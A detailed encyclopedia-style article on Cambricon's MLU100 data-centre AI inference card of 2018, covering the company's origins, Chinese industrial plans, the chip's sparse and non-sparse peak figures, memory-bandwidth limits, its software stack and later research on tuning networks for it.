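# The Cambricon MLU100: China's 2018 Cloud AI Accelerator Card

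## Cambricon and China's push for AI chips, 2016–2018

The MLU100 (Chinese name 思元100, Siyuan 100) was a chip for running neural networks in data centres, and the name also covered the plug-in card that carried it. Cambricon, a Beijing company that came out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, launched it in Shanghai on 3 May 2018. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) made the chip. State media presented it as China's first cloud AI chip, meaning one that worked in remote servers rather than in a phone or camera. The American companies Nvidia and Intel then dominated that market, according to *Cambricon Reaches for the Cloud With a Custom AI Accelerator*, an article on the trade site WikiChip Fuse. Less than a year before the launch, the Chinese government had admitted in an official plan that the country was behind in high-end chips.

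### What an accelerator card does

A neural network is mostly a long series of multiplications and additions. Each layer multiplies its input numbers by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the results on. A server's central processor (CPU) can do this arithmetic, but slowly. An accelerator card is a circuit board with a specialised chip and its own memory that plugs into a slot in the server and takes over the arithmetic. The CPU still runs the program and sends the card the data.

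In 2018 the usual AI accelerator was a graphics processor (GPU). Cambricon's *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2020), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, argues for a more specialized chip. It says that GPU makers must support graphics and scientific computing in every new product, which reduces efficiency, while a designer who drops those uses can devote the whole chip to neural networks. Google had applied the same idea in 2016 with its Tensor Processing Unit.

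Such cards are used for training and inference. In training, a program feeds a neural network large numbers of labelled examples and gradually adjusts its weights until it gives the right answers. Inference is the use of the trained network on new data, such as a newly uploaded photo. Cambricon designed the MLU100 for inference, which takes less computation than training and can use less precise arithmetic.

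The precision a calculation needs determines which number format a chip can use. FP16 stores each number as a 16-bit floating-point value. Because the point can move, the format covers both very small and fairly large numbers. INT8 stores each number as an 8-bit integer, which allows only 256 values. If a layer's weights all lie between −1 and 1, an engineer can spread the integers from −127 to 127 evenly over that range. A weight of 0.7312 then becomes 93, which represents 0.7323. FP16 comes closer, at 0.7310. Many trained networks lose little accuracy with INT8, and circuits for 8-bit integers are smaller and faster.

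Chip makers therefore quote two speeds, one for INT8 in trillions of operations per second (TOPS) and one for FP16 in trillions of floating-point operations per second (TFLOPS). A chip that reaches 128 TOPS in INT8 is not equivalent to one that reaches 128 TFLOPS in FP16.

### Out of the Institute of Computing Technology

Chen Tianshi, Cambricon's chief executive, had been a researcher at the Academy's Institute of Computing Technology (ICT). He and his brother Chen Yunji worked there on neural-network processors, in a project that began in 2008. In 2015, people who later helped found Cambricon built a prototype deep-learning processor on TSMC's 65 nm process, which was old by then.

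The company was founded on 15 March 2016 with a registered capital of only 900,000 yuan. Chen Tianshi held 70% of it, and Zhongke Suanyuan, a state-owned firm under ICT's supervision, held 30%. The China Daily article *New chip an intelligent move for Cambricon* (He, 2018) also names Chen Yunji as a founder, though he was not among the first shareholders. By January 2018, later investors had diluted Chen Tianshi's stake to 51.3% and Zhongke Suanyuan's to 25.7%.

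Besides holding shares, ICT gave the company an exclusive, permanent licence to a set of its processor patents. Cambricon told investors that these patents did not involve its core technology, but that it had used one group of them, on how data moves through a processor, in its first two phone designs and in the MLU100. Some ICT staff also worked part-time for Cambricon, and at the end of 2019 they made up about 4% of its research and development staff.

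For its first two years, Cambricon earned its money by licensing its designs and sold no chips of its own. Under this kind of licence, the customer pays a fixed fee in stages while it builds the design into its own chip, then a royalty based on how many of those chips it sells. Cambricon's main customer was HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design subsidiary. The first design, the Cambricon-1A of 2016, became the neural-network part of HiSilicon's Kirin 970, the main chip in Huawei's Mate 10 phone.

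Licensing brought in 7.7 million yuan in 2017, or 98.95% of the revenue from Cambricon's main business, and 116.7 million yuan in 2018, or 99.69%. Huawei's HiSilicon paid all of the 2017 licensing revenue and 97.94% of the 2018 total. Relying on one customer left Cambricon in a weak position, and Huawei turned to its own designs soon afterwards.

A data-centre chip could bring in other buyers, but selling cards was harder than licensing designs, which left the manufacturing to the customer. Cambricon had to order wafers from TSMC, pay firms such as ASE or Amkor to package and test the chips, find a board maker to mount them, and then get the cards through the server makers' own tests of speed, stability and power. For the engineering, it could start from its phone designs. Cambricon told WikiChip Fuse that the MLU100 was in effect a scaled-up version of them, in both computing power and power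 consumption.

### The plans of 2017

On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (translated into English in *Full Translation*, Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017). The plan called for China to be in step with the most advanced countries by 2020, with a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan; to achieve major breakthroughs in theory and lead the world in some technologies by 2025, with an industry worth more than 400 billion yuan; and to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. It listed high-end chips, basic theory and core algorithms among the fields in which China lacked major original results. It also listed neural network processors as a technology for researchers to work on, but that entry has no figure for speed or power.

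Five months later, the industry ministry set numerical targets in an action plan for 2018 to 2020, issued with a notice dated 12 December 2017. As translated by Triolo and Kania (2018) in *Translation*, the plan called for cloud neural-network chips that would reach 128 TFLOPS in 16-bit floating point by 2020, with an energy efficiency of more than 1 TFLOPS per watt. For chips in phones, cars and other terminals, it set only an efficiency target, also more than 1 TFLOPS per watt at 16 bits. The ministry also wanted these chips in large-scale commercial use in areas including driverless cars, security systems and homes.

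This was an ambitious target for a country with no established maker of such chips. Nvidia's Tesla V100 was then the leading chip in data centres. Its faster version had a peak of 120 TFLOPS for deep learning and drew 300 watts, according to the comparison in *Cambricon, Makers of Huawei's Kirin NPU IP, Build A Big AI Chip* (Cutress, 2018). That is 0.4 TFLOPS per watt. The ministry wanted China to have, within three years, a slightly faster chip that used less than half the power.

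The MLU100 did not reach the ministry's target of 128 TFLOPS. Its best-known launch figure, 128 TOPS, was for INT8 operations. At the same setting, its advertised FP16 peak was 64 TFLOPS at 80 watts, half the target speed, and that figure assumed the chip could skip multiplications by zero. Strictly speaking, the target did not apply to the MLU100, because the ministry had set it for cloud training chips.

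At the launch, CGTN's *Cambricon reveals China's first server-based AI chip* (2018) put the development time at almost two years, so work must have begun around the middle of 2016, a year before the State Council's plan. The plans therefore did not prompt the chip's development either. But a fund of the State Development and Investment Corporation, a state-owned holding company, did invest 150 million yuan in a round that Cambricon's shareholders approved on 18 July 2017, two days before the plan came out.

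### Announcement and launch

Chen Tianshi announced the MLU series at a company event in Beijing in November 2017. He promised two chips within 18 months, both on TSMC's 16 nm process, as Chu reported in *China AI unicorn Cambricon to launch smart chips using TSMC 16nm process*. The MLU100 was meant for inference in data centres and in small and medium-sized servers, and the MLU200 for training, aimed at companies with their own AI research centres. Chen also wanted Cambricon to have 30% of China's market for high-performance AI chips and its technology in a billion devices worldwide within three years. At the end of 2017, the company had 80 employees and revenue of 7.8 million yuan for the year.

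The MLU100 took six months, and Chen presented it in Shanghai on 3 May 2018 together with the Cambricon-1M, a new design for phones and other devices. Lenovo, Sugon and iFlytek showed products that worked with the MLU100. Chen argued that deep learning still ran on general-purpose CPUs and GPUs, and that neither suited networks on the scale of the human brain. CGTN reported that his example was a Google project from some years earlier, which had used more than 10,000 CPUs to train a network to recognise cats' faces. The example did not fit the MLU100 well, because the MLU100 was not a training chip.

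Reports differed on who had released the chip. Xinhua, the state news agency, wrote that the Academy had released it and Cambricon had developed it. The Academy posted this account on its website (Chinese Academy of Sciences, *China Releases Its First Cloud AI Chip*, 2018), and China Daily ran it too (*China releases its first cloud AI chip*, 2018). The next day China Daily printed a report by its own correspondent, He, that credited Cambricon, as did a Shanghai paper in *1st cloud AI chip unveiled* (SHINE). The share register supports the reports that credited Cambricon. The Academy had trained the chief executive, licensed some of the patents and kept about a quarter of the shares through ICT's holding firm, but Chen controlled the company, and the chip was its product.

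The launch came less than three weeks after the United States barred its companies from selling parts to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. American officials accused ZTE of breaching a settlement over sanctions on Iran and North Korea, and the ban brought its operations to a halt. Xinhua, He, CGTN, WikiChip Fuse and Cutress did not mention ZTE in covering the MLU100. The nearest thing to a reference is a remark by Tong Fuyao, a senior vice-president of Lenovo, about combining Cambricon's "homegrown chips" with Lenovo's platforms.

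The link to ZTE came later and concerned chips in general. In December 2018, *China's Efforts to Build the Semiconductors at AI's Core* (2018), an analysis from the think tank New America, described how the ban had hardened China's resolve to make its own. It cited a speech to Chinese legislators by Tan Tieniu, a scholar at the Academy, who held up the ban as proof that the country needed core technologies under its own control. The MLU100 would have been a poor example of such a technology because, although Cambricon had designed it in China, the company relied on TSMC to manufacture it. In those years Cambricon also bought its design software and ready-made circuit blocks mainly from the American firms Cadence and Synopsys and the British firm ARM. An export ban like the one that stopped ZTE could have hurt Cambricon as well.

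### The claim to be first

Some reporters were cautious from the start about calling the MLU100 "China's first cloud AI chip". CGTN wrote that it was "dubbed" this, and Synced's *Cambricon Unveils its First AI Chip for Cloud Computing* (2018) described it only as the first in Cambricon's new series for the cloud.

The label holds when the MLU100 is compared with its two best-known Chinese rivals. Baidu, the search company, announced its Kunlun chip in July 2018, two months after the MLU100, and in December New America still described Kunlun as unavailable in significant commercial quantities. Huawei presented two Ascend chips in October 2018, the 910 for data centres and the 310 for smaller servers close to the user. HiSilicon designed its chips solely for Huawei's own products, so other server makers could not simply buy an Ascend chip. In July 2020 Cambricon described both as still at the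 promotion stage, though Cambricon was a competitor.

Bitmain, a Chinese company that dominated the market for bitcoin-mining chips, launched an AI chip called the BM1680 in 2017 and marketed it as a tensor processing unit, the name of Google's data-centre chip. If the BM1680 counts as a cloud chip, Cambricon was not first. Cambricon later made a narrower claim in its prospectus, calling the MLU100 China's first "high-peak" cloud AI chip (中国首款高峰值云端智能芯片), which does not rule out an earlier, slower one.

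These are all announcement dates, and Cambricon's lead in shipments is much harder to establish. On 26 May 2018, more than three weeks after the launch, Cutress looked for the card on Lenovo's website and concluded that it did not seem to be available yet. Such delays were normal, since customers spent a long time testing a new card and moving their software to it before they bought in quantity. Cambricon's main-business revenue for 2018, excluding licensing, was about 363,000 yuan (roughly 55,000 US dollars), which is the most it can have earned that year from the MLU100 and everything else it sold.

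## The chip, the card and what the peak figures meant

In the first weeks after the launch, outsiders had little to judge the MLU100 by except its published specifications. WikiChip Fuse listed these for two modes. In "balanced" mode the chip ran at 1.0 GHz, with peaks of 128 TOPS in INT8 and 64 TFLOPS in FP16, at 80 watts. In "high-performance" mode it ran at 1.3 GHz, with peaks of 166.4 TOPS and 83.2 TFLOPS, at 110 watts. CGTN rightly called the peak figures theoretical, since a chip would reach them only if every arithmetic unit were busy in every clock cycle.

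The 16 nm chip covers 326.5 square millimetres, about the area of an 18 mm square. Its card fitted a 16-lane PCI Express 3.0 slot, the kind that servers use for graphics cards, and came with 16 or 32 GB of DDR4, the memory that servers also use for their CPUs. Memory bandwidth matters almost as much as the speed of the chip itself. WikiChip's *MLU100* lists four memory channels and a rate of 3.2 billion transfers a second. Together the channels carry 256 bits, or 32 bytes, in each transfer, which gives a bandwidth of 102.4 GB per second.

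### Thirty-two cores

The chip has 32 cores. *DLFusion* (Liu, Leng and colleagues, 2020), a study of how to make networks run faster on the card, gives each core's peak as 4 TOPS in INT8 and 2 TFLOPS in FP16 at 1 GHz. Multiplying by 32 gives the launch figures of 128 TOPS and 64 TFLOPS. A 30% faster clock raises them to 166.4 TOPS and 83.2 TFLOPS.

Power rises 37.5%, from 80 watts in balanced mode to 110 in high-performance mode, which is more than the increase in speed. INT8 efficiency therefore falls from 1.6 TOPS per watt to about 1.5. This is normal, because a chip usually needs a higher voltage to run at a higher clock speed, and its power consumption grows with the square of the voltage.

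Cambricon did not reveal the internal design of the cores, according to Liu and colleagues. *The Pitfall of Evaluating Performance on Emerging AI Accelerators* (Jiang, Li and Zhan, 2019) describes the layout of what is very probably the same chip. The paper calls it only "ACC-1", but it has 32 cores and runs on CNML and CNRT, two parts of Cambricon's software platform. The cores form four groups of eight, each with its own memory controller, and a network on the chip connects the groups.

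In its prospectus, Cambricon explains in general terms how its processors divide the work. A tensor unit does most of the arithmetic, including convolutions, in which a small grid of weights slides across an image. A vector unit handles simpler steps that act on one number at a time, such as replacing negative results with zero. A third unit, similar to the arithmetic unit of a CPU, handles branches in the program. The processors also have their own fast memory, and software decides what to keep there, whereas in a CPU the hardware does this automatically.

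### Skipping zeros

Three weeks after the launch, Cutress reported that all the speeds relied on "sparse data modes being enabled", a qualification missing from the reports by WikiChip Fuse and Synced. Sparsity is the share of zeros in a network's weights or data. Many trained networks have large numbers of weights so close to zero that engineers can set them to exactly zero with little loss of accuracy, which is called pruning. Multiplying by zero adds nothing to a sum, so a chip that detects the zeros can skip those multiplications.

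Suppose a layer has to multiply eight inputs by eight weights and add up the products, and six of the weights are zero. Chip makers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, so this counts as 16 operations. A chip with two multipliers that processes every weight needs four clock cycles, which is 4 operations per cycle. One that skips the six zeros finishes in one cycle. It performs only 4 operations, but its maker can count all 16 and advertise four times the speed.

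Cambricon's 2020 prospectus gives the MLU100 non-sparse peaks of 32 TOPS in INT8 and 16 TFLOPS in FP16 at 1 GHz. It lists the 128 TOPS and 64 TFLOPS advertised at launch as "sparse-equivalent" peaks (稀疏等效理论峰值), which also count the multiplications by zero that the chip skips. These are four times what the chip could reach on a network without zeros, and reaching them required skipping at least three of every four multiplications. If the chip can skip a share *s* of the multiplications, its best possible INT8 speed is 32 ÷ (1 − *s*) TOPS, up to the limit of 128. If half the multiplications in a network involve a zero, for example, the chip could reach at most 64 TOPS.

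The sparse mode did speed up real networks. On ACC-1, Jiang and colleagues found that the chip processed more images per second as the share of zero weights rose. But the user had to prune the network first, which the launch figures did not indicate.

The non-sparse figures also support Cambricon's description of the MLU100 as a scaled-up phone design. The 1H16, a version of Cambricon's 2017 phone design, has a non-sparse peak of 0.5 TFLOPS in FP16 or 1 TOPS in INT8 at 1 GHz, and a sparse-equivalent peak of 2 TFLOPS in FP16. The MLU100's corresponding peaks of 16, 32 and 64 are exactly 32 times as high. The ability to skip zeros also came from the phone designs, since the Cambricon-1A of 2016 already had it.

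Cambricon puts the chip's non-sparse efficiency at about 0.5 TOPS per watt in INT8, much lower than the 1.6 calculated from the launch figures. The company gives 1 to 2 TOPS per watt as the mainstream level for inference chips in 2020. The chip's non-sparse FP16 peak was an eighth of the industry ministry's target for 2020.

Cambricon gave its next cloud chip, the MLU270 of 2019, the same headline figure of 128 TOPS in INT8, this time without mentioning sparsity. TSMC made it on the same 16 nm process, and it was only 13% larger. Its speed on a network without zeros had quadrupled, but a buyer could not have seen this by comparing the two headline figures.

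### Getting data to the cores

Even the non-sparse peak assumes that the cores never wait for data. Weights and inputs have to travel from the card's memory to the chip, and results often have to travel back. The roofline model, which Liu and colleagues applied to the MLU100, expresses this limit in a formula:

attainable speed = the lesser of (peak speed) and (memory bandwidth × operation intensity)

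Operation intensity is the number of operations done for each byte moved to or from memory. Liu and colleagues calculated it by dividing a layer's operation count by the combined size of its input, weights and output. The attainable speed rises with operation intensity until it reaches its peak, then stays there.

The two lines meet where the memory delivers data just fast enough to keep the chip at its peak. At the MLU100's advertised FP16 speed, this point is 625 operations per byte (64 trillion operations per second ÷ 102.4 billion bytes per second). For INT8, it is 1,250. High-performance mode raises these figures to about 813 and 1,625 because the cores run faster while memory bandwidth stays the same.

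A layer from VGG-19, an image-recognition network that Liu and colleagues used, shows how hard this is to achieve. The layer takes in a 224 × 224 grid with 64 numbers at each point and produces another grid of the same size, using 3 × 3 grids of weights. By Liu and colleagues' formula, it needs 2 × 224 × 224 × 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 operations, or about 3.7 billion. Each number takes two bytes in FP16, so the input and output take 6.4 million bytes each and the weights take 74,000, for a total of 12.9 million. The operation intensity is therefore about 286 operations per byte, and the memory limits the layer to about 29 TFLOPS, less than half the advertised 64.

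That is still above the non-sparse peak of 16 TFLOPS, so the arithmetic units would limit this layer if there were no zeros to skip. With enough zeros, memory would become the limit, and skipping them would speed the layer up by at most 1.8 times instead of four. The chip can do better if it compresses the data or keeps results on the chip between layers. Compressing the weights alone would hardly help here, because they make up less than 1% of the traffic.

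Fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, need far more data for the same amount of arithmetic. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, and processing a single image uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition. In FP16 that is about one operation per byte, which limits the card to roughly 0.1 TFLOPS. If the card processes 64 images together, it can fetch each weight once and use it 64 times, which raises the limit to about 6 TFLOPS.

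Nvidia's V100 needed much less reuse of data to reach its peak. Its two versions had peaks of 112 and 120 TFLOPS and a memory bandwidth of 900 GB/s, so the break-even point was about 124 to 133 operations per byte. Its HBM2 memory had a 4,096-bit connection, against 256 bits on Cambricon's card. The MLU100's DDR4 reasonably matched the chip's non-sparse FP16 peak, which needs 156 operations per byte, but was too slow for the advertised peak in a layer like the VGG-19 example.

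Nvidia's peak speed was also hard to reach. One reader of Cutress's article, who claimed to write software for Nvidia's chips, commented that reaching 40–50% of the V100's theoretical speed was a very good result.

### The comparison with the V100

Cutress's table listed the MLU100's 128 TOPS and the V100's 120 TFLOPS in the same "Deep Learning" row, so the new chip looked slightly faster at little more than a quarter of the power. Readers objected in the comments the same day. The V100's figure is for its tensor cores, circuits that multiply 16-bit floating-point (FP16) numbers and add up the products in 32 bits, while the MLU100's is for 8-bit integers (INT8). For a network that loses too much accuracy in INT8, the MLU100's advertised peak is 64 TFLOPS, compared with the V100's 120. One commenter, Yojimbo, proposed comparing the tensor cores with the MLU100's FP16 figure. The table below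 makes that comparison, using the MLU100's balanced mode.

| | MLU100, sparse | MLU100, non-sparse | V100, PCI Express card | V100, faster version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak in FP16 (TFLOPS) | 64 | 16 | 112 | 120 |
| Power (watts) | 80 | 80 | 250 | 300 |
| TFLOPS per watt | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.4 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 102.4 | 102.4 | 900 | 900 |
| Break-even point (operations per byte) | 625 | 156 | 124 | 133 |

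On a network with enough zeros, the MLU100 had a little over half the V100's peak speed and about twice its efficiency. On a network without zeros, it had about a seventh of the speed and half the efficiency. The MLU100 was therefore more efficient than the V100 only if a customer could prune its networks far enough.

Other writers confused the formats too. Synced reported the MLU100's speeds as 128 and 166.4 TFLOPS, which would have put it ahead of the V100 in floating-point arithmetic. Liu and colleagues wrote that the MLU100 had a higher peak than the V100 in both FP16 and INT8. This is true only if one counts the MLU100's sparse mode and ignores the V100's tensor cores. Without its tensor cores, the V100 reaches 28 to 30 TFLOPS in FP16 and, according to Yojimbo, 60 TOPS in INT8, well above the MLU100's non-sparse peaks of 16 and 32.

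The V100 was also a chip for training. A closer rival to the MLU100 was the Tesla T4, an inference card that Nvidia released in September 2018, within months of the MLU100's launch. In a product comparison for investors, Cambricon listed the T4 at a peak of 130 TOPS in INT8 and about 2 TOPS per watt, and the MLU100 at 32 TOPS and about 0.5 TOPS per watt. By these figures, the T4 had about four times the MLU100's non-sparse speed and efficiency.

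### The cards in later papers

The cards in research papers differed slightly from those announced. Liu and colleagues used the MLU100-C3, which had 8 GB of memory instead of 16 or 32. Jiang and colleagues also give 8 GB in a table of AI accelerators, where the card's name is misprinted as "MUL100-C". The C3 had the same bandwidth of 102.4 GB/s, so the smaller memory did not make it slower. 8 GB was also not a tight limit for the networks of the time. The weights of VGG-19, a large one, take up about 0.3 GB in FP16.

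The power figures are harder to reconcile. Jiang and colleagues list 75 watts, while Liu and colleagues list a thermal design power of 110 watts for a card running at 1 GHz, a speed for which the launch figure was 80 watts. The numbers probably measure different things. Thermal design power is the amount of heat the cooling system must be able to remove, whereas Cambricon's prospectus gives "below 75 watts" as the chip's typical consumption during inference. The difference mattered to buyers because a standard PCI Express slot supplies at most 75 watts, and a card that draws more needs a separate power cable.

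### Design and manufacture

Like Nvidia and HiSilicon, Cambricon is "fabless", meaning it has no factory. Its engineers first decide the chip's overall structure and instruction set. They then describe the circuits in a specialised programming language, and software converts this description into a list of components and connections. Finally, they place the components and route the wiring between them to produce the layout TSMC needs to make the wafers.

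A mistake in the layout is expensive, so engineers test the design before sending it for manufacture. Cambricon used HAPS-80, a prototyping system that imitates a chip before it exists. Synopsys (2018), which sells HAPS-80, announced on the day of the launch that the system had sped up software development and testing for the new cloud chip. Chen Tianshi said in the announcement that it also let customers start on their own software early.

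ASE, Amkor and the mainland Chinese company JCET packaged Cambricon's chips, enclosing each one and adding electrical contacts.

In 2018 Cambricon spent 152 million yuan, 62% of all its purchases, on licences for design tools and ready-made circuit blocks, and 30 million yuan on wafers. These sums also covered work on other chips. It bought much of this through agents. A Shanghai trading company supplied products from Cadence and Synopsys, and a Shenzhen company supplied TSMC's wafers. Cambricon warned investors that some of its suppliers' products were scarce or exclusive, and that it could not switch to new suppliers quickly and cheaply.

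## How neural networks ran on the MLU100

Programmers could use the MLU100's cores only through Neuware, Cambricon's software platform, because the company did not publish the chip's low-level instructions. A network's speed therefore depended on Neuware and a few settings it offered, as well as on the chip.

### From a trained network to the cores

Engineers usually build and train a network in a framework such as Caffe or TensorFlow, which saves the layers and their weights in a file. According to Cambricon's *MLU100-D Series Intelligent Processing Card User Manual* (2018), Neuware accepted networks from TensorFlow, Caffe, Caffe2 and MXNet. It also accepted ONNX, a file format for moving networks between frameworks.

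Cambricon supplied a modified version of Caffe. Programmers could keep using their usual Python or C++ commands, while the modified Caffe passed each layer to CNML, Cambricon's library of network operations. CNML worked through CNRT, the runtime that controlled the card.

Cambricon's proposal to add its processors to MXNet describes the steps that follow. The program creates an operation, such as a convolution, and sets its attributes. CNML then compiles the operation on the server's CPU, translating it into instructions for the card and rearranging the weights so that the card can process them faster. To run the operation, the software copies the instructions and data into the card's memory, where the cores read them. The results then go back to the server. In the MXNet design, CNML compiles each operation only once, before its first run, so compilation does not delay later images.

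The CPU puts each task into a CNRT queue and can then do other work, such as preparing the next images, while the card works. Tasks in one queue run in order, and tasks in different queues can run at the same time. When the program needs a result, it adds a synchronisation task to the queue and waits for that task to finish.

Programmers could also run a finished network without Caffe, in an "offline" mode. They converted the network into a .cambricon file, which CNRT then loaded and ran. This was convenient but left little room for tuning, according to Liu, Leng and colleagues (2020) in *Survey and design of paleozoic*. CNRT offered only on/off settings for fusing layers and skipping zeros, and programmers could not change them after the file was created. Networks in ONNX format also ran more slowly than those from other frameworks, and the researchers could not find out why because CNRT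 hid its inner workings.

Calling CNML directly gave programmers much more control but required far more code. ResNet-50, a 50-layer image-recognition network, took 6,225 lines. CNML lacked some operations, and users could not program new ones. It did not offer the form of batch normalisation (a step that rescales a layer's results) that ResNet needs, so Liu and colleagues built it from two simpler operations. Their tool, Paleozoic, generated the program from an ONNX file and cut the code for ResNet-50 to 1,180 lines.

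### How many cores to use

CNML let the programmer choose how many of the 32 cores should share an operation. Using all of them was often slower than using fewer. *DLFusion*, Liu and colleagues' other study of the card, gave every layer of a network the same number of cores and then varied that number. ResNet-18 ran fastest on 4 cores and VGG-19 on 16.

The difference comes from the amount of work in each layer. A convolution in ResNet-18 averages about 0.17 billion operations, compared with 2.27 billion in VGG-19. If 32 cores share the ResNet-18 layer, each gets about 5 million operations. A core running at its non-sparse FP16 peak of 0.5 TFLOPS would finish these in about 11 microseconds, so even a short fixed startup time for the layer would be a large share of the total time.

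Liu and colleagues also found that small layers did not fully use even one core. They generated many artificial layers of different sizes, ran them on the card and compared the speeds with the roofline model's predictions. The measured speeds fell well short, and layers with the same operation intensity ran at different speeds. A layer's total operation count was a better predictor of speed, which rose with the count up to a critical point and then levelled off. The next most important factor was the number of channels, which is how many values a layer stores at each point of its grid.

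Part of the shortfall probably arose because Liu and colleagues used the sparse-mode figure as the peak. If their artificial layers contained no zeros, no core could have exceeded a quarter of that speed.

Another way to use many cores is to give them different images, which is called data parallelism. In *Improve Image Classification by Convolutional Network on Cambricon* (2019), He, Chen and colleagues combined the two methods on a 32-core Cambricon card, presumably an MLU100. They ran ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photos. The fastest arrangement divided the images into eight groups and used four cores for each group. It took 1,715 milliseconds, but the paper does not give the number of images processed in that time, so the result cannot be compared with results from other chips. Running more threads on the CPU made the card slower because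 the threads competed for the same cores, and some combinations ran out of memory.

### Fusing layers

Without fusion, the card wrote each layer's output to its memory and read it back as the next layer's input. CNML let programmers fuse several layers into one block and compile them together. The cores could then pass results on inside the chip, and the second layer could start before the first had finished.

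Suppose a network has two consecutive layers like the VGG-19 layer in the bandwidth calculation, each with a 224 × 224 grid. Together they need 7.40 billion operations and, run separately, move 25.8 MB in FP16. Fused, they move only the first layer's input, the second layer's output and both sets of weights, a total of 13.0 MB. Fusion therefore roughly doubles the operation intensity, from 286 to about 570 operations per byte, and raises the memory limit from about 29 TFLOPS to about 58.

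Moving this data to and from memory takes at least 0.25 milliseconds for the two separate layers and 0.13 milliseconds for the fused pair. Whether fusion makes the pair run faster depends on the zeros. Without any, the arithmetic takes at least 0.46 milliseconds, longer than the memory transfers even for the separate layers. With enough zeros, the arithmetic could take as little as 0.12 milliseconds, and fusion could then nearly halve the total time.

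Fusion helps more with layers that do very little arithmetic. After a convolution, a network often replaces all negative results with zero. As a separate layer on the same 224 × 224 grid, this step would read and write 12.8 MB, almost as much as the convolution, for only 3.2 million simple operations. Fusing it with the convolution avoids this extra memory traffic. Earlier compilers fused such simple steps with a convolution, but CNML could also put several convolutions into one block.

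The drawback is that cores sharing a fused block have to repeat some of each other's work. Each output point of a 3 × 3 convolution depends on the neighbouring input points. If 16 cores divide the 224 × 224 grid into 56 × 56 squares, a core in the middle needs a 58 × 58 square of the first layer's output to produce its square of the second layer's output. It computes the extra border itself, although the neighbouring cores compute the same points. This adds 7% to its work on the first layer. With four such layers in the block, the core needs a 62 × 62 square from the first layer, which adds 23%. With 16 layers, its work on the first layer more than doubles.

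Liu and colleagues built three test networks, each with 16 identical convolutions taken from ResNet or VGG, and ran them with the layers fused into blocks of different sizes. The best block size was different for each network, and blocks that were too large slowed the network down. Fusing layers that suited very different numbers of cores was also a mistake, because all layers in a block had to use the same number.

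### Automatic tuning

A programmer could not find the best settings by trying them all. In a network of 50 layers, the layers on either side of each of the 49 boundaries can be fused or kept separate, and each resulting block can use 1 to 32 cores. Liu and colleagues calculated that this gives about 8 × 10⁷⁵ combinations.

Their program, DLFusion, uses two rules instead. It first estimates the best number of cores for each layer, which rises in proportion to this sum:

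0.316 × log₂(channels) + 0.659 × log₂(operations)

The researchers derived the two weights from their measurements on the card. Doubling the operation count raises the estimate about twice as much as doubling the number of channels.

DLFusion then goes through the network from the first layer to the last, adding layers to a block. After adding each layer, it divides the block's total operations by the average of the layers' estimated core counts to get the work per core. Once each core has enough work to reach its top speed, DLFusion closes the block and starts another. Closing the block at this point also limits the repeated work at the edges. DLFusion rounds the block's average core count down to a power of two, such as 4 or 8, and uses that number of cores for every layer in the block.

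Liu and colleagues tested DLFusion on AlexNet, MobileNet, VGG-19 and two versions of ResNet. The tuned networks processed 3.6 to 7.9 times as many images per second as the same networks on one core without fusion. ResNet and MobileNet, whose layers are small, gained mainly from fusion. VGG-19 gained more from using additional cores.

These speedups are weak evidence of how good the card was, because the baseline was the same card using only one of its 32 cores, rather than a GPU. Dividing the work perfectly among all 32 cores would have made the networks 32 times as fast even without fusion, so DLFusion achieved at most a quarter of that speedup.

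A more demanding test compared DLFusion with an exhaustive search over a smaller set of options. The search tried eight core counts and only blocks whose length was a multiple of four layers. DLFusion came within 10% of the best result from this search, and the gap was smaller for deeper networks. It therefore found good settings quickly, although the best of all 8 × 10⁷⁵ combinations may have been faster.

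### Accuracy and the speed of the whole server

DLFusion's tests measured only speed. Jiang and colleagues also checked how many answers stayed correct when a chip they called "ACC-1" used INT8 or skipped zeros. Identifying ACC-1 as the MLU100 is an inference, supported by the chip's software and core layout and by the paper's authorship. Two of the three authors presented a separate paper that named the MLU100 at a conference in November 2019 (Li and Jiang, *Performance Analysis of Cambricon MLU100*). All three worked at ICT, the institute from which Cambricon came, so they were not complete outsiders, but their results were not flattering to the chip.

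The INT8 test measured how often each of 12 networks gave the right top answer on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos. All 12 were less accurate in INT8 than in FP16. GoogleNet lost the most, dropping 1.388 percentage points from 68.0% to 66.6%. MobileNet lost 1.254 points, and AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet each lost more than 0.6. The other seven lost less, and for some, such as ResNet-101, the loss was negligible.

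Jiang and colleagues measured both hardware speed, which counts only the chip's work, and end-to-end speed, which also includes reading the images and sending them to the card. INT8 raised the hardware speed considerably, but Inception-V3 and SqueezeNet became slower end to end. The researchers attributed this to an imbalance between the card and the CPU that supplied its data. If a CPU can prepare 1,000 images a second, a chip that can process 2,000 will spend half its time waiting. This explains why a faster chip might not help, but not why the whole system would slow down, and the paper does not examine that further.

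The same limit reduced the benefit of pruning. In a test of ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the chip kept getting faster as the share of zero weights rose, but the end-to-end gains shrank because the server could not supply images fast enough. End-to-end speed therefore depended partly on the buyer's own CPUs and software, which a comparison of chips' peak speeds would not have shown.

In *A systematic study on benchmarking AI inference accelerators*, Jiang, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) looked for the fastest settings that also met an accuracy target. They tested an accelerator that they called Diannao and described as based on Cambricon's instruction set. It may be the MLU100 again. For DenseNet-121, another image-recognition network, they required an accuracy of 73%. The fastest configuration used INT8 and skipped zeros, but it missed the target. They chose the next fastest, which used FP16 and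 skipped no zeros, and so used neither of the features behind the MLU100's advertised 128 TOPS.

The study removed the smallest weights individually and did not tailor its methods to each network, so more careful pruning could do better. *XDN* (Li, Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) removed whole channels from ResNet-50, fused its layers, and reported a significant speedup on Cambricon chips with no loss of accuracy. Removing whole channels leaves a smaller, ordinary network, so the gain does not depend on whether a chip can skip individual zeros.

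The MLU100-D had no fan and relied on the server's airflow for cooling. According to Cambricon, the chip halved its clock speed above 87°C and shut down above 90°C. A network could therefore run at half speed in a badly cooled server, even if the programmer had tuned it well.

### A test against an Nvidia card

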